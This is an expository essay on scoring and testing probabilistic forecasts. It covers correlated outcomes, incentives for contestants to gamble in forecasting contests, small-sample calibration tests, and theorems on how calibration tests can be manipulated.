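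Averaging separate scores cannot reward a forecaster for understanding how outcomes depend on each other, because one who ignores the dependence but gives the same probability for each outcome gets the same score. *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (Marcotte, Zantedeschi and colleagues, 2023) measured this problem for numeric forecasts. The study used forecasts with known errors, each sized so that the joint log score would detect it 80% of the time with 30 outcomes. When the error was in the correlations, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), averaged over the separate quantities, detected it only 8% or 9% of the time, compared with the 5% expected by chance.

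In the same study's example of a network of solar power plants, removing the correlations from an otherwise correct forecast cut the operator's profit by 2.3%. The joint log score always detected the missing correlations, but the CRPS did no better than chance.

Other rules can score dependence without the log score's unlimited penalties. One is the variogram score, which compares the expected gap between two quantities with the gap that occurred. For two yes/no questions, it amounts to a Brier score on whether exactly one of the events will happen. The forecaster in the example above gives that a 4% chance, whereas someone who agreed on each event's probability but treated the events as independent would give it 32%.

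Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) caution in *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* that the variogram score cannot detect an error that shifts every quantity by the same amount. Similarly, a forecaster who gives each event 80% and both together 78% would give a 4% chance to exactly one, and so would get the same score as the forecaster who gives each event 20%. The variogram score is therefore useful only alongside an ordinary score for each question. Marcotte and colleagues found that it would also need hundreds or thousands of outcomes to match the joint log score at detecting missing correlations.

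The main drawback of joint forecasts is how much work they take. A complete joint forecast requires 15 probabilities for four yes/no questions and 255 for eight. A simpler method is to name the shared cause and ask forecasters for its probability, then for the probability of each event with and without it. That requires nine probabilities for four questions and 17 for eight, roughly twice as many as forecasting each question separately.

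A participant might have given these nine numbers for the four AI outcomes: a 10% chance of "fast progress in language models"; chances of 70%, 60%, 80% and 20% for the outcomes if it came; and chances of 2.6%, 1.3%, 13.4% and 0.3% if it didn't. The participant's overall probability for each outcome would match the superforecasters' figure. But they would have given all four outcomes together a 0.67% chance, which is more than 200 times the product of those four overall probabilities and more than three times the product of the experts' probabilities.

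Joint scoring would make such a comparison fair, but the result would still count as one cluster and could not replace evidence from other causes. Few participants in a tournament of 172 questions would fill in conditional probabilities for all of them. These probabilities are most worth collecting for the few clusters where the forecasters disagree most, because a wrong assumption about dependence would distort the comparison most there.

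When questions resolve at different times, regular updates can largely replace conditional questions. The forecaster in the first example scores ln 0.20 = −1.61 when the first event happens. If they then raise the second event to 90% and it happens too, they add ln 0.90 = −0.11, and the total is the joint score of −1.71. This requires only one revised forecast. Updating does not help when a single model announcement resolves several benchmark questions at once, so conditional probabilities are most worth collecting for those questions.

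## How contests reward gambling on a shared cause

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecaster wants the best expected score. Most forecasting contests reward the top-ranked forecasters with money, a title or attention, and someone who wants to finish first may do better by misreporting. The incentive to misreport is strongest when many questions depend on one cause, because a single bold guess about that cause can win the contest.

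*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one question. One forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If the first reports 95% instead, they win whenever the event happens. By their own estimate, this raises their chance of winning to 80%, but it worsens their expected Brier score from 0.16 to 0.18.

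Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) show in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically report probabilities closer to 0% or 100% than they believe. This makes well-calibrated forecasters look overconfident, although a reader who knows about the incentive can adjust for it.

### One coin flip behind forty questions

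Suppose forty questions all resolve "yes" if a fair coin lands heads and "no" if it lands tails. An honest forecaster says 50% on each and always gets an average Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who says 100% on each gets 0 if the coin lands heads and 1 if it lands tails. The gambler's expected score is 0.5, which is twice as bad, but the gambler still beats the honest forecaster half the time.

In a contest of ten honest forecasters, all would tie, and each would have a 10% chance of the prize. If one switched to gambling, that person's chance would rise to 50%. If one gambler backed heads and another backed tails, one of the two would always win.

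A small exaggeration is enough at first. If nine people say 50%, a tenth who says 51% wins half the time and worsens their expected score by only 0.0001. But a second gambler can beat the first by saying 52%, and the competition pushes both towards 100%.

The winner's record also looks like much stronger evidence than it is. An analyst who treated the forty outcomes as independent would favour the gambler's probabilities by more than a trillion to one, when the correct ratio is 2 to 1.

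Paleka and colleagues describe a milder version. A hidden coin flip decides whether every question has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of a "yes". One gambler always says 2/3, another always says 1/3, and the honest forecaster says 1/2. The gambler who guessed the coin correctly has an expected log score of −0.64 per question, the other gambler has −0.87, and the honest forecaster has −0.69 either way. Averaged over the coin flip, each gambler's expected score is −0.75, so honesty is better on average. But the honest forecaster finishes first only about one time in seven with 40 questions. With 100 questions, which would usually favor the better forecaster, that falls to about 4% of the time, because the gambler who guessed correctly is more likely to come out ahead.

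The 2024 US presidential election was a real example of a shared cause. If asked in September 2024 whether the government would resume collecting student loan payments in 2025, an honest forecaster would have estimated the chance under each possible winner and averaged the two. Someone trying to top a ranking would have done better to assume that one candidate was certain to win and answer every question on that basis. Paleka and colleagues add that the gambler could bet on whichever candidate would make the following year easier to predict.

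### Winners who described the strategy

Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022* (2023) reports on a contest in which 508 people answered 71 questions about the coming year. The winner, Ryan Kupyn, a forecasting researcher at Amazon, said he had tried to maximise his chance of winning instead of the accuracy of each answer. He thought the other entrants were underrating the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine, and that an invasion would also affect inflation and asset prices. He therefore gave those outcomes higher probabilities than he would have given them in isolation, since "last place was no worse than second". He thought his predictions would have been much worse than the average entrant's if Russia had not invaded.

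Kupyn also looked for outcomes that few rivals would predict, because a correct answer doesn't help anyone win if everyone gives it. The person who finished eighth admitted being overconfident on purpose for the same reason. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 college basketball prediction contest, who built one model of the games and another of his competitors' entries, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

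These winners may still have been skilled. Kupyn was right that the crowd was underestimating the chance of an invasion, and he worked out what else an invasion would affect. But much of his lead came from that one judgment and his willingness to stake many answers on it.

The speed of AI progress can be a shared cause, as the invasion was. Someone who gave a 90% chance to all four of the AI results from the 2022 tournament would have an average Brier score of 0.01. If progress had stalled and none of the four had happened, the same forecasts would have scored 0.81. Either score would be the same whether the forecaster chose 90% after careful study or to stand out.

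Public attention works like a contest with very few prizes. After a surprising advance, journalists look for the people who predicted it, and few readers ask how many others made equally bold predictions that failed. A forecaster's celebrated record on AI may therefore reflect boldness more than skill. Many bold forecasters sincerely believe what they say, but readers can't distinguish them from gamblers by seeing history unfold only once.

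### Incentives on forecasting platforms

When a contest has few questions, gambling can improve a forecaster's chance of a top finish even without a shared cause. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a perfect forecaster competing against 30 weaker ones on five numeric questions. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when honest, and 17.3% of the time after distorting its forecasts on two questions. That distortion was the best of many the researchers tried, so luck may account for part of the gain.

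In another simulation, with ten yes/no questions, some skilled forecasters changed whichever answer was closest to 50% to either 0% or 100% at random. Over 10,000 runs, these gamblers were the most likely to reach the top five. Honest forecasters of the same skill were the least likely, behind even the unskilled ones.

Sempere and Lawsen also count the title of superforecaster as a prize, because Good Judgment recruited superforecasters from the top 2% of forecasters on its public site. But candidates had to make more than 100 predictions, so a lucky gamble would help them less than in a ten-question contest.

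The timing of rewards can also distort forecasts. One forecaster said that a "yes" on a question about a US antitrust lawsuit would earn him a lot of points, while a "no" was likely to take five years, by which time he wouldn't care. Many questions about AI risk can likewise resolve "yes" early but "no" only after years.

Good Judgment Open's scoring rule added to this problem in 2021, because it averaged a forecaster's scores only over the days before the question resolved. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves "no" after a year. A forecaster would get the best expected score by saying 74% during those two weeks, because they would make up the whole score if the event happened but only 2/52 of it otherwise. Sempere and Lawsen propose giving questions that resolve early proportionally less weight.

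### When contestants stay honest

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves a limited version of what organisers often assume, that honesty becomes the best strategy once a contest has enough questions. Two contestants will report close to their true beliefs if each thinks their own chance of winning is roughly between 20% and 80%, and if they are uncertain enough about how their scores will differ. Adding questions brings their reports closer to their beliefs, provided the contest remains close.

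The clear favourite in a contest has an incentive to be cautious rather than to gamble. Suppose the favourite knows that ten independent events each have a 90% chance, while everyone else says 50%. Reporting 90% gives the favourite a 93% chance of finishing first. Reporting 70% raises that chance to 99%, even though it worsens the favourite's expected score. Monroe and colleagues show that this incentive can persist however many questions there are.

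They expect exaggeration to return when there are more than two strong contestants, because each must then beat the best of the others. Their proof also assumes that the events are independent. The public debate about AI has many contestants, and the outcomes they forecast depend on few independent causes, so the result offers little reassurance there.

### Replacing the ranking with a lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest can't guarantee a strict incentive for honesty unless it chooses the winner partly at random. Their first solution is a lottery that works as follows:

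1. Give each contestant a score between 0 and 1 on each question, such as 1 minus the Brier score.
2. Start each of the n contestants with a 1/n chance of winning.
3. Raise or lower that chance by 1/n times the gap between the contestant's score and the average score of the others.
4. Average the resulting chances over all the questions, and draw the winner.

The idea of comparing each person with the average of the others comes from a payment scheme in Kilgour and Gerchak's *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (2004). Contestants can't affect the others' scores, so they maximise their chance of winning by maximising their own expected score, however strongly the outcomes are correlated. In the coin-flip contest with nine honest opponents, gambling would reduce a contestant's chance of the prize from 10% to 7.5%.

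The drawback is that nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, where n is the number of entrants. With 508 entrants, even a flawless forecaster would have at most a 0.4% chance, so winning would be almost no evidence of skill.

Their second solution holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the questions are independent, honesty is still the best strategy, and the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as questions are added. But a shared cause makes gambling worthwhile again. When the coin lands the gambler's way, they have an advantage in every lottery, so with enough questions their overall chance of winning again approaches 50%. Witkowski and colleagues also prove that no contest can reliably identify the best forecaster if all the questions are copies of one another.

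*Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) proposes another randomised contest, which needs fewer questions but accepts slightly dishonest reports. According to *WOMAC* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2025), no meaningful contest had used either approach, partly because organisers dislike choosing winners at random.

Srinivasan and colleagues still rank contestants but score each one against the average forecast of the most accurate other contestants instead of against the outcome. In a test on 50 questions about 2023, these scores predicted people's performance on questions left out of the calculation better than ordinary Brier scores did. But all the questions concerned the same year, so a lucky bet on a shared cause could have helped on both the scored questions and the ones left out. If one cause decided every outcome,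 the most accurate contestants would be the gamblers who had guessed right, and the method would reward others for agreeing with them. The paper assumes independent questions and suggests applying the method to each cluster of questions separately, which wouldn't help when a single cause decides a whole cluster.

### Paying for scores instead of rank

A simpler remedy is to pay everyone in proportion to their score. If a contest pays $100 × (1 − average Brier score), the honest forecaster in the coin-flip example is certain to get $75, while the gambler gets $100 or nothing, an average of $50. Correlation doesn't change the expected payment, so honesty is the best strategy for anyone who cares only about average pay. People who dislike risk may still move their forecasts towards 50%, especially if one cause decides their entire payment.

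Organisers seldom pay this way, because one large prize attracts more attention and is easier to administer. Sempere and Lawsen also warn that neither payments nor lotteries will remove the incentive to gamble if forecasters care more about reputation than money, since they can publicise their best results and leave out the rest. Keeping the winners anonymous would help, but readers could then no longer use the contest to decide whom to trust.

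Scoring joint forecasts reduces the gambler's advantage without eliminating it. In the hidden-coin example from Paleka and colleagues, an honest forecaster scored this way would still always finish behind one of the gamblers, but never by more than 0.69 log points in total. With separate scoring, the expected gap over 40 questions is about 2.3 points.

### Testing over separate periods

Evaluating forecasters over separate periods makes a gambler guess the outcomes of several shared causes instead of one. The table shows how often a gambler who picks a side at random for each cause beats a forecaster who always says 50%, if the causes are independent, each is equally likely to go either way, and each decides the same number of questions.

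| Independent causes | Gambler says 0% or 100% | Gambler says 40% or 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 19% | 50% |
| 10 | 5% | 38% |
| 40 | 0.03% | 21% |

A few periods are enough to discourage reckless gambles but not mild ones, which do less harm to the forecasts. Choosing forecasters by their past results can still reward luck. If 1,000 people each guessed five coin flips, about 31 would get all five right.

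Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) reports that five of the top 15 forecasters from 2022 entered again and scored, on average, in the 88th percentile. This suggests that they were skilled, but less so than their 2022 results implied. However, five volunteers are a small sample. Ezra Karger's results are better evidence of skill than a single win would be, because he placed near the top twice. He finished seventh in 2022 and beat all but four of 4,215 entrants in 2023, when he could consult prediction markets and other people's forecasts.

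For AI, separate periods help only if fast progress in one is weak evidence about progress in the next. Someone who always bets on fast progress could win several times in a row because of one persistent trend.

Paleka and colleagues also suggest reporting how much a forecaster's scores vary as well as their average, as financial analysts often do for an investor's returns. In the coin-flip contest, variation between questions wouldn't expose the gambler, because a gambler who guesses right scores 0 on all forty questions and an honest forecaster scores 0.25 on all of them. Variation between causes would expose the gambler, but two or three causes are too few to measure that variation well.

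A more useful check is to recalculate each person's score as if the shared cause had gone the other way. The winning gambler's score would change from 0 to 1, while the honest forecaster's would stay at 0.25. An analyst can do this for AI questions before any of them resolve, by listing the outcomes expected under fast and slow progress and scoring everyone against both lists. A large gap between the two scores shows that a record depends on one judgment, but not that the judgment was a gamble, because a well-informed and confident expert would have the same gap. It is better to publish the gap beside the score than to penalize forecasters for it, because a penalty would push honest forecasters towards 50%.

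## Testing calibration in small samples

In the coin-flip contest, the gambler who backs the right side is perfectly calibrated, because every event given a 100% chance happened. The honest forecaster says 50% forty times and sees either all forty events happen or none of them. If the questions were independent, the chance of such a lopsided result would be about two in a trillion, so a test that assumes independence would reject the honest forecaster as miscalibrated.

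Calibration tests compare how often events happened with how often the stated probabilities implied they would, then check whether chance could explain the difference. Statisticians developed most of them for weather forecasts and medical models, where there are hundreds or thousands of cases to test. The tests miss large errors when there are only a few dozen questions, and they can make a well-calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated when the outcomes are correlated.

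### Twenty forecasts of 10%

The exact binomial test applies when a forecaster gives the same probability to several independent events. The analyst adds up the binomial probabilities of every count at least as extreme as the one that occurred.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of twenty events a 10% chance, and none of them happens. A calibrated forecaster would expect two events but would see none 0.9²⁰ = 12% of the time, so this result is only weak evidence that the forecasts were too high. Because zero is the lowest possible count, twenty questions can never show at the 5% level that 10% was too high, even if the events were impossible. That would take 29 questions without an event, or 299 for forecasts of 1%.

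Forecasts that are too low are easier to detect. If the forecast of 10% is right, five or more of the twenty events happen only 4.3% of the time, so an analyst could reject the forecast when at least five happen. This test would detect the error only 37% of the time if the true probability is 20%, and 76% of the time if it is 30%.

### The beta-binomial correction

If six of the twenty events happen and the outcomes are independent, the tail probability is 1.1%, which would be strong evidence against the forecaster. If the outcomes instead have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, which raises the standard deviation of the count from 1.3 to 3.5. Six events are then about 1.2 standard deviations above the expected two, instead of 3.0.

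The standard deviation is a rough guide here because the distribution of the count is very lopsided. The beta-binomial model gives exact probabilities. It treats the cluster as if nature first drew one probability for all twenty events, then decided each event independently with that probability. The first draw comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For an average probability p and a correlation r, its two parameters are

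a = p(1 − r)/r and b = (1 − p)(1 − r)/r.

With p = 0.1 and r = 0.3, a is 0.23 and b is 2.1. The shared probability is then below 1% about 43% of the time and above 30% about 11% of the time. A forecaster who cannot tell whether the shared probability is high or low is right to forecast 10%, but will usually see either very few events or many.

| Events out of 20 | Chance if independent | Chance with correlation 0.3 |
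|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 55% |
| 5 or more | 4.3% | 16% |
| 6 or more | 1.1% | 13% |
| 11 or more | under 0.001% | 4.5% |

Ignoring the correlation would nearly quadruple the rate of false alarms at the threshold of five events. To keep that rate below 5%, the analyst would have to raise the threshold to eleven.

Correlation also causes the opposite error, in which a lucky cluster of outcomes makes bad forecasts look good. Suppose the forecaster says 10% but the average probability is really 30%. If the events were independent, a reassuring count of two or fewer would occur only 3.5% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, it would occur 35% of the time, and there would be no events at all 15% of the time. The corrected test, with its threshold of eleven, accounts for how little evidence one cluster provides but can't add to that evidence, so it would catch this forecaster only 22% of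 the time.

Miscalibration is easier to detect when the same number of questions is spread over more independent causes. If the twenty events form five independent clusters of four, the standard deviation of the count is 1.8, and a count of six is 2.2 standard deviations above the expected value. Reporting the result for several assumed correlations is sensible, as it is for score differences. The model also assumes that every event in a cluster is equally likely and equally sensitive to the shared cause.

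### When the forecasts differ

Most forecasters use many different probabilities. A reliability diagram plots how often events happened against each stated probability, so a calibrated forecaster's points lie near the diagonal. Cleo, the invented forecaster with perfect discrimination, has one point at 5%, where the events never happened, and another at 30%, where they always did.

When the stated probabilities are nearly all different, the analyst must sort them into bins, and the choice of bins can change how well calibrated the forecasts look. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, and the three diagrams looked very different. The one with ten bins had a sharp spike near 25%, where a bin held very few forecasts.

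Spiegelhalter's Z, named after the statistician David Spiegelhalter, avoids bins. It compares the forecaster's Brier score with the score they should expect if their probabilities are right. For a forecast p and an outcome y, the difference between the two is (y − p)(1 − 2p), so the statistic is

Z = Σ(y − p)(1 − 2p) / √[Σ(1 − 2p)² p(1 − p)].

Values of Z beyond about ±2 suggest miscalibration. The factor 1 − 2p is zero at 50%, so the test cannot assess a forecaster who says 50% every time, and it gives little weight to forecasts near 50%. Errors can also cancel across questions. The normal approximation also fails in small samples. If six of twenty events forecast at 10% occur, Z is 2.98, which corresponds to a tail probability of 0.14%, about an eighth of the exact figure.

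The Hosmer–Lemeshow test is common in medicine. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (Henzi, Puke and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual version, which sorts the forecasts into ten groups of equal size. For each group, the analyst calculates (observed − expected)²/expected for the events and for the non-events, then adds up the results from all the groups. If the forecasts are calibrated, the total approximately follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are groups, or two fewer if the analyst fitted the forecasting model to the same data.

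That approximation requires a large enough expected count in every cell, as *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) notes. A common rule of thumb is at least five, so a group of 10% forecasts needs at least fifty questions. Cleo has only ten, and the tests give conflicting results for her.

| Test | What it compares | Cleo's p-value |
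|---|---|---|
| Exact, 30% forecasts only | 4 events with 1.2 expected | 0.8% |
| Exact, all ten forecasts | 4 events with 1.5 expected | 3.8% |
| Spiegelhalter's Z | Brier score of 0.1975 with 0.1125 expected | 16% |
| Hosmer–Lemeshow, chi-square | Counts in both groups | 0.8% |
| Hosmer–Lemeshow, exact | Counts in both groups | 4.1% |

The chi-square approximation makes the evidence against Cleo look five times as strong as it is. With forty questions there is no reason to use it, because a computer can use the forecaster's own probabilities to calculate the exact value from every possible outcome, or estimate it by simulating many of them.

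Even with exact calculation, the analyst still chooses how to group the predictions. Henzi and colleagues grouped predictions of credit card defaults in 80 reasonable ways, using data from a set of 30,000 cardholders in Taiwan. For a single prediction method, the p-values ranged from 0 to 0.91. An analyst could have found a defensible test to support either praising or condemning that method, even with a sample far larger than any forecasting tournament provides.

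### The bias in calibration error

Machine learning researchers often report expected calibration error, the average gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. Cleo's is 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.31.

Gaps in either direction count as positive, so chance gaps raise the average error instead of cancelling out. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave the same ten probabilities as Cleo would have an average error of 12 points. Using more bins increases the error. For forty perfectly calibrated forecasts close to 50%, the expected error is about 6 points in a single bin and about 19 points in ten bins of four.

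*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) measured the bias by simulating forecasts with a known calibration error. The usual estimate was most biased for perfectly calibrated forecasts. Bins with equal numbers of forecasts gave less bias than bins of equal width, and two corrected estimators did better still. But even the best method needed more than 10,000 cases to detect a true error of 2%, and with fewer than 500 cases it could reliably detect only errors above 10%.

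A calibration error from 40 questions means little by itself, and comparing it with one from 400 questions favours the forecaster who answered more. It is fairer to simulate outcomes from each forecaster's own probabilities and measure how far their actual error exceeds the simulated average.

### Isotonic diagrams and consistency bands

Dimitriadis and colleagues developed a reliability diagram that chooses its own bins. They call it CORP, and it rests on one assumption, that events given higher probabilities don't happen less often. The method, known as isotonic regression, works as follows:

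1. Sort the forecasts from lowest to highest and write down each outcome as 0 or 1.
2. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, merge the two and replace both with their average.
3. Repeat until the values never fall.

For example, if forecasts of 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 60% have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1, the middle three merge into a bin with a frequency of one-third. The lowest forecast gets 0% and the highest gets 100%. Two analysts with the same data will draw the same diagram, but with so few forecasts, each end of the curve may depend on a single outcome.

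Consistency bands show how far a calibrated forecaster's curve could stray from the diagonal by chance. The analyst assumes the forecast probabilities are correct, simulates the outcomes many times, redraws the curve each time, and marks the range that contains the middle 90% of the curves at each probability. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) prefers these bands to confidence bands, which surround the estimated curve, because they directly address whether chance alone could explain a departure from the diagonal. The 90% applies at each probability separately, so a calibrated forecaster's curve may still fall outside the band at some probabilities.

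The standard bands assume that the cases are independent, or at least interchangeable. For twenty events forecast at 10%, the band runs from 0% to 20%. Simulating from the beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.3 widens it to 0% to 50%. The wider band is appropriate when the questions share a cause, and it shows that most observed frequencies would be compatible with good calibration.

### Testing as the outcomes arrive

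E-values, introduced earlier as winnings from a bet against a hypothesis, can also test calibration. When the forecaster gives an event probability p, the bettor names an alternative probability q. The bettor's money is then multiplied by q/p if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it doesn't. If p is right, the bettor neither gains nor loses money on average.

A bettor who chooses 30% against forecasts of 10% triples their money after each event and keeps 78% of it after each non-event. If six of twenty events happen, $1 becomes 3⁶ × 0.778¹⁴ = $21.60, just above the usual threshold of $20. A bettor who had chosen 20% would have only $12.30. If none of the twenty events happens, even the best possible bet turns $1 into only $8.20.

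Henzi and colleagues avoid guessing q by estimating it from one part of the data and betting on the rest. In their simulations, the resulting test rejected calibrated forecasts at most 1% of the time, but it had less power than the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. Their smallest simulated sample had 1,024 cases, so the method offers little help with 40 cases.

Monitoring forecasts over time can reveal errors that an overall test would miss. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) describes a weather forecaster whose predictions are biased one way for half a year and the other way for the next half, so the biases cancel in the annual figures. A forecaster who first underestimated AI progress and then overcorrected could look calibrated for the same reason.

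Sequential testing also works well when outcomes share a cause, provided the forecaster can revise after each outcome. Each forecast then only has to be calibrated given the outcomes already known. In the coin-flip contest, the honest forecaster would say 50% on the first question, learn which way the coin had landed, and give the right answer with certainty on the other 39, leaving the bettor nothing to win on them.

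This protection disappears when many questions are open at once. For a regular series of forecasts made k periods ahead, *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) raises the threshold from 20 to 20 × 2.72 × ln k, or about 135 for monthly forecasts made a year ahead. If twenty questions open and resolve together, there is no sequence to test, and the analyst must model the correlation between their outcomes.

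### The coverage of intervals

For numeric questions, the simplest equivalent of a calibration test is coverage, the share of results that fall inside the stated intervals. A calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals should contain the result 80% of the time, which an analyst can check with a binomial test. Out of 20 independent intervals from such a forecaster, 12 or fewer would contain the result about 3% of the time. If the intervals were too narrow and their true coverage was only 60%, an analyst who used 12 as the cutoff would detect the problem 58% of the time.

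Correlation weakens this test just as it weakens the test for yes/no questions. If misses have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of the number of hits rises from 1.8 to 4.6, so 12 hits are less than one standard deviation below the expected 16.

Coverage also doesn't show the direction of the misses. A central 80% interval should leave about 10% of results on each side. A forecaster with four misses out of twenty has exactly 80% coverage, but if all four results were above their intervals, the forecasts may have been too low throughout. If a calibrated forecaster had four independent misses, all four results would be above their intervals one time in sixteen.

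When a forecaster gives a full distribution, the analyst can find the percentile at which each result fell. Arnold and colleagues explain that these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. A pile-up at both ends means that the distributions were too narrow, a hump in the middle means that they were too wide, and a tilt means that they were biased. Arnold and colleagues also provide a version of this test for forecasts that give only a few percentiles, as most published AI forecasts do.

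A forecaster can easily fake coverage of almost exactly 80% by giving extremely wide intervals on sixteen questions and extremely narrow ones on four, but none of those intervals would be useful.

### Why calibration is not skill

The conclave example from Paleka and colleagues shows the same weakness for yes/no questions. A forecaster who knows nothing about the 100 cardinals and gives each a 1% chance is certain to look perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of them will win. A better-informed forecaster who gives five front-runners 10% each cannot look perfectly calibrated on those five, because either none or one of them will win, making the observed frequency 0% or 20%. Paleka and colleagues add that a similar problem arises even when the outcomes are uncorrelated.

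Foster and Hart (2023) give a starker case, in which it rains every second day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right. Another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25. The difference comes entirely from how well they separate rainy days from dry ones, which Foster and Hart call refinement. In *Calibeating*, they conclude that evaluators should use the Brier score to identify expertise, because anyone can make their calibration score as small as they like.

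They also show how to correct a badly calibrated forecaster's probabilities without losing the forecaster's knowledge. Their method replaces each probability with the average outcome on the earlier occasions when the forecaster used it. Applying it to Cleo would soon show that her "30%" means nearly certain. Over a long sequence, the corrected forecasts match the Brier score she would have had with perfect calibration. With ten questions, though, each average would be based on only a handful of outcomes.

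Foster and Hart (2026) write in *Proper Calibeating* that good calibration carries over to every bounded proper scoring rule, but an advantage in refinement may not. The ranking of two perfectly calibrated forecasters can therefore reverse under a different rule.

### How an ignorant forecaster can pass

Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that someone who knows nothing can deliberately pass a calibration test. In their game, a forecaster gives a chance of rain each day and an adversary, "Nature", chooses the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, Nature can ruin the forecaster's calibration by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. But some method of choosing forecasts partly at random achieves good calibration in the long run against every possible sequence of weather.

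Their later survey, *Calibration* (2011), sketches the proof that a suitable forecasting method exists and requires no knowledge of the weather. Suppose Nature had to reveal its strategy first, including any randomisation. The forecaster could then calculate the true chance of rain each day, round it to one of a fixed set of values, and be almost perfectly calibrated. The minimax theorem, a basic result about games in which one player's loss is the other's gain, implies that a forecaster who can randomise can do equally well without seeing Nature's strategy.

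An obvious defence is to test calibration separately on subsets of the forecasts, but one forecasting method eventually passes every check a computer program could carry out. Foster and Vohra consider weather that repeats the pattern dry, dry, rain, rain. A forecaster who says 50% every day is calibrated overall, on even days and on odd days, even though rain always follows two dry days. An examiner could add a check for that pattern, and then for others.

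*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) extended the result beyond calibration. Suppose a test reaches a verdict after a finite number of outcomes, and someone who knows the true probabilities will pass it at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are. Then an ignorant forecaster also has a strategy that passes at least 95% of the time, whatever sequence of outcomes occurs. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known ones.

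If the true probability could be anything, anyone can pass a calibration test based on one outcome by forecasting 50%. An expert might correctly give that forecast, so the test has to accept it whether or not the event happens.

Even beating a respectable benchmark may not show skill. Pomatto (2019), in *Testable Forecasts*, considers a test that a forecaster passes by giving the actual sequence of outcomes a higher probability than the benchmark did. With ten yes/no events there are 1,024 possible sequences. The forecaster can pick one at random, give it zero probability, and spread the probability the benchmark gave it over the others. They then pass unless that sequence occurs, which is at least 99.9% of the time. If the benchmark treats all sequences as equally likely, their margin is a factor of only 1.001. Requiring a larger margin would prevent this, but it would also fail a true expert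 who agreed with the benchmark.

The theorems depend on assumptions that an examiner can sometimes reject:

- **The truth could be anything.** Pomatto shows that some tests do work if everyone agrees to limit the possible processes in a suitable way. The examiner then compares the forecaster with an imaginary rival who starts out uncertain about which of those processes is at work.
- **The examiner sees only forecasts about what actually happened.** Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests*, found that tests which an ignorant forecaster cannot pass do exist, but they have to use predictions that are contingent on data not yet observed.
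- **The forecaster is trying to fool the test.** An honest forecaster who fails a well-designed test has still revealed a problem.

The first escape is hard to use for AI because forecasters disagree about what kind of process AI progress is. The second is more practical. Asking forecasters what they would predict if a benchmark result came in high, and if it came in low, reveals beliefs that a single set of probabilities leaves out. With forty questions, however, low statistical power is a bigger worry than cheating, because it lets many honest but badly calibrated forecasters pass too.

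### Comparing two forecasters instead

These results apply only partly to comparisons between forecasters, because comparing forecasters doesn't require deciding whether anyone's forecasts are correct in an absolute sense. If one forecaster knows the true probabilities, the likelihood ratio in favour of any rival is an e-value, however the rival chooses their forecasts, so the rival has at most a 5% chance of ever leading by 20 to 1. An ignorant forecaster can look consistent with the outcomes but can't reliably gain a large lead over someone who knows more.

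Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017), in *On comparison of expert*, start from the properties a fair comparison of two forecasters should have. It should ignore the forecasters' identities, and it should never prefer the wrong forecaster when the other has the correct model. If an event occurs that one forecaster considered possible and the other had ruled out, the first should have some chance of winning. They prove that essentially only one test has all these properties. It follows the likelihood ratio over an infinite sequence of outcomes, and it may return no verdict.

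The test can avoid errors because it is allowed to return an inconclusive verdict. If the two forecasters' views are close enough, even unlimited data may not separate them. A more serious limitation is that the test needs an infinite sequence, although Kavaler and Smorodinsky mention a companion paper that uses the same approach to build a finite test. They also discuss earlier work by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, which used an ordinary finite likelihood ratio. If one forecaster knows the truth, either that test identifies them or the other forecaster's predictions were close to theirs. Like any test that gives useful verdicts from limited data, it can sometimes pick the wrong person.

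Kavaler and Smorodinsky also describe Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration test, which checks calibration separately for each combination of the forecasters' probabilities. An analyst might take all the questions on which one person said 10% and another said 30%, then see which figure was closer to how often the events happened. This comparison focuses on the forecasters' disagreements, but it divides a short record into even smaller groups.

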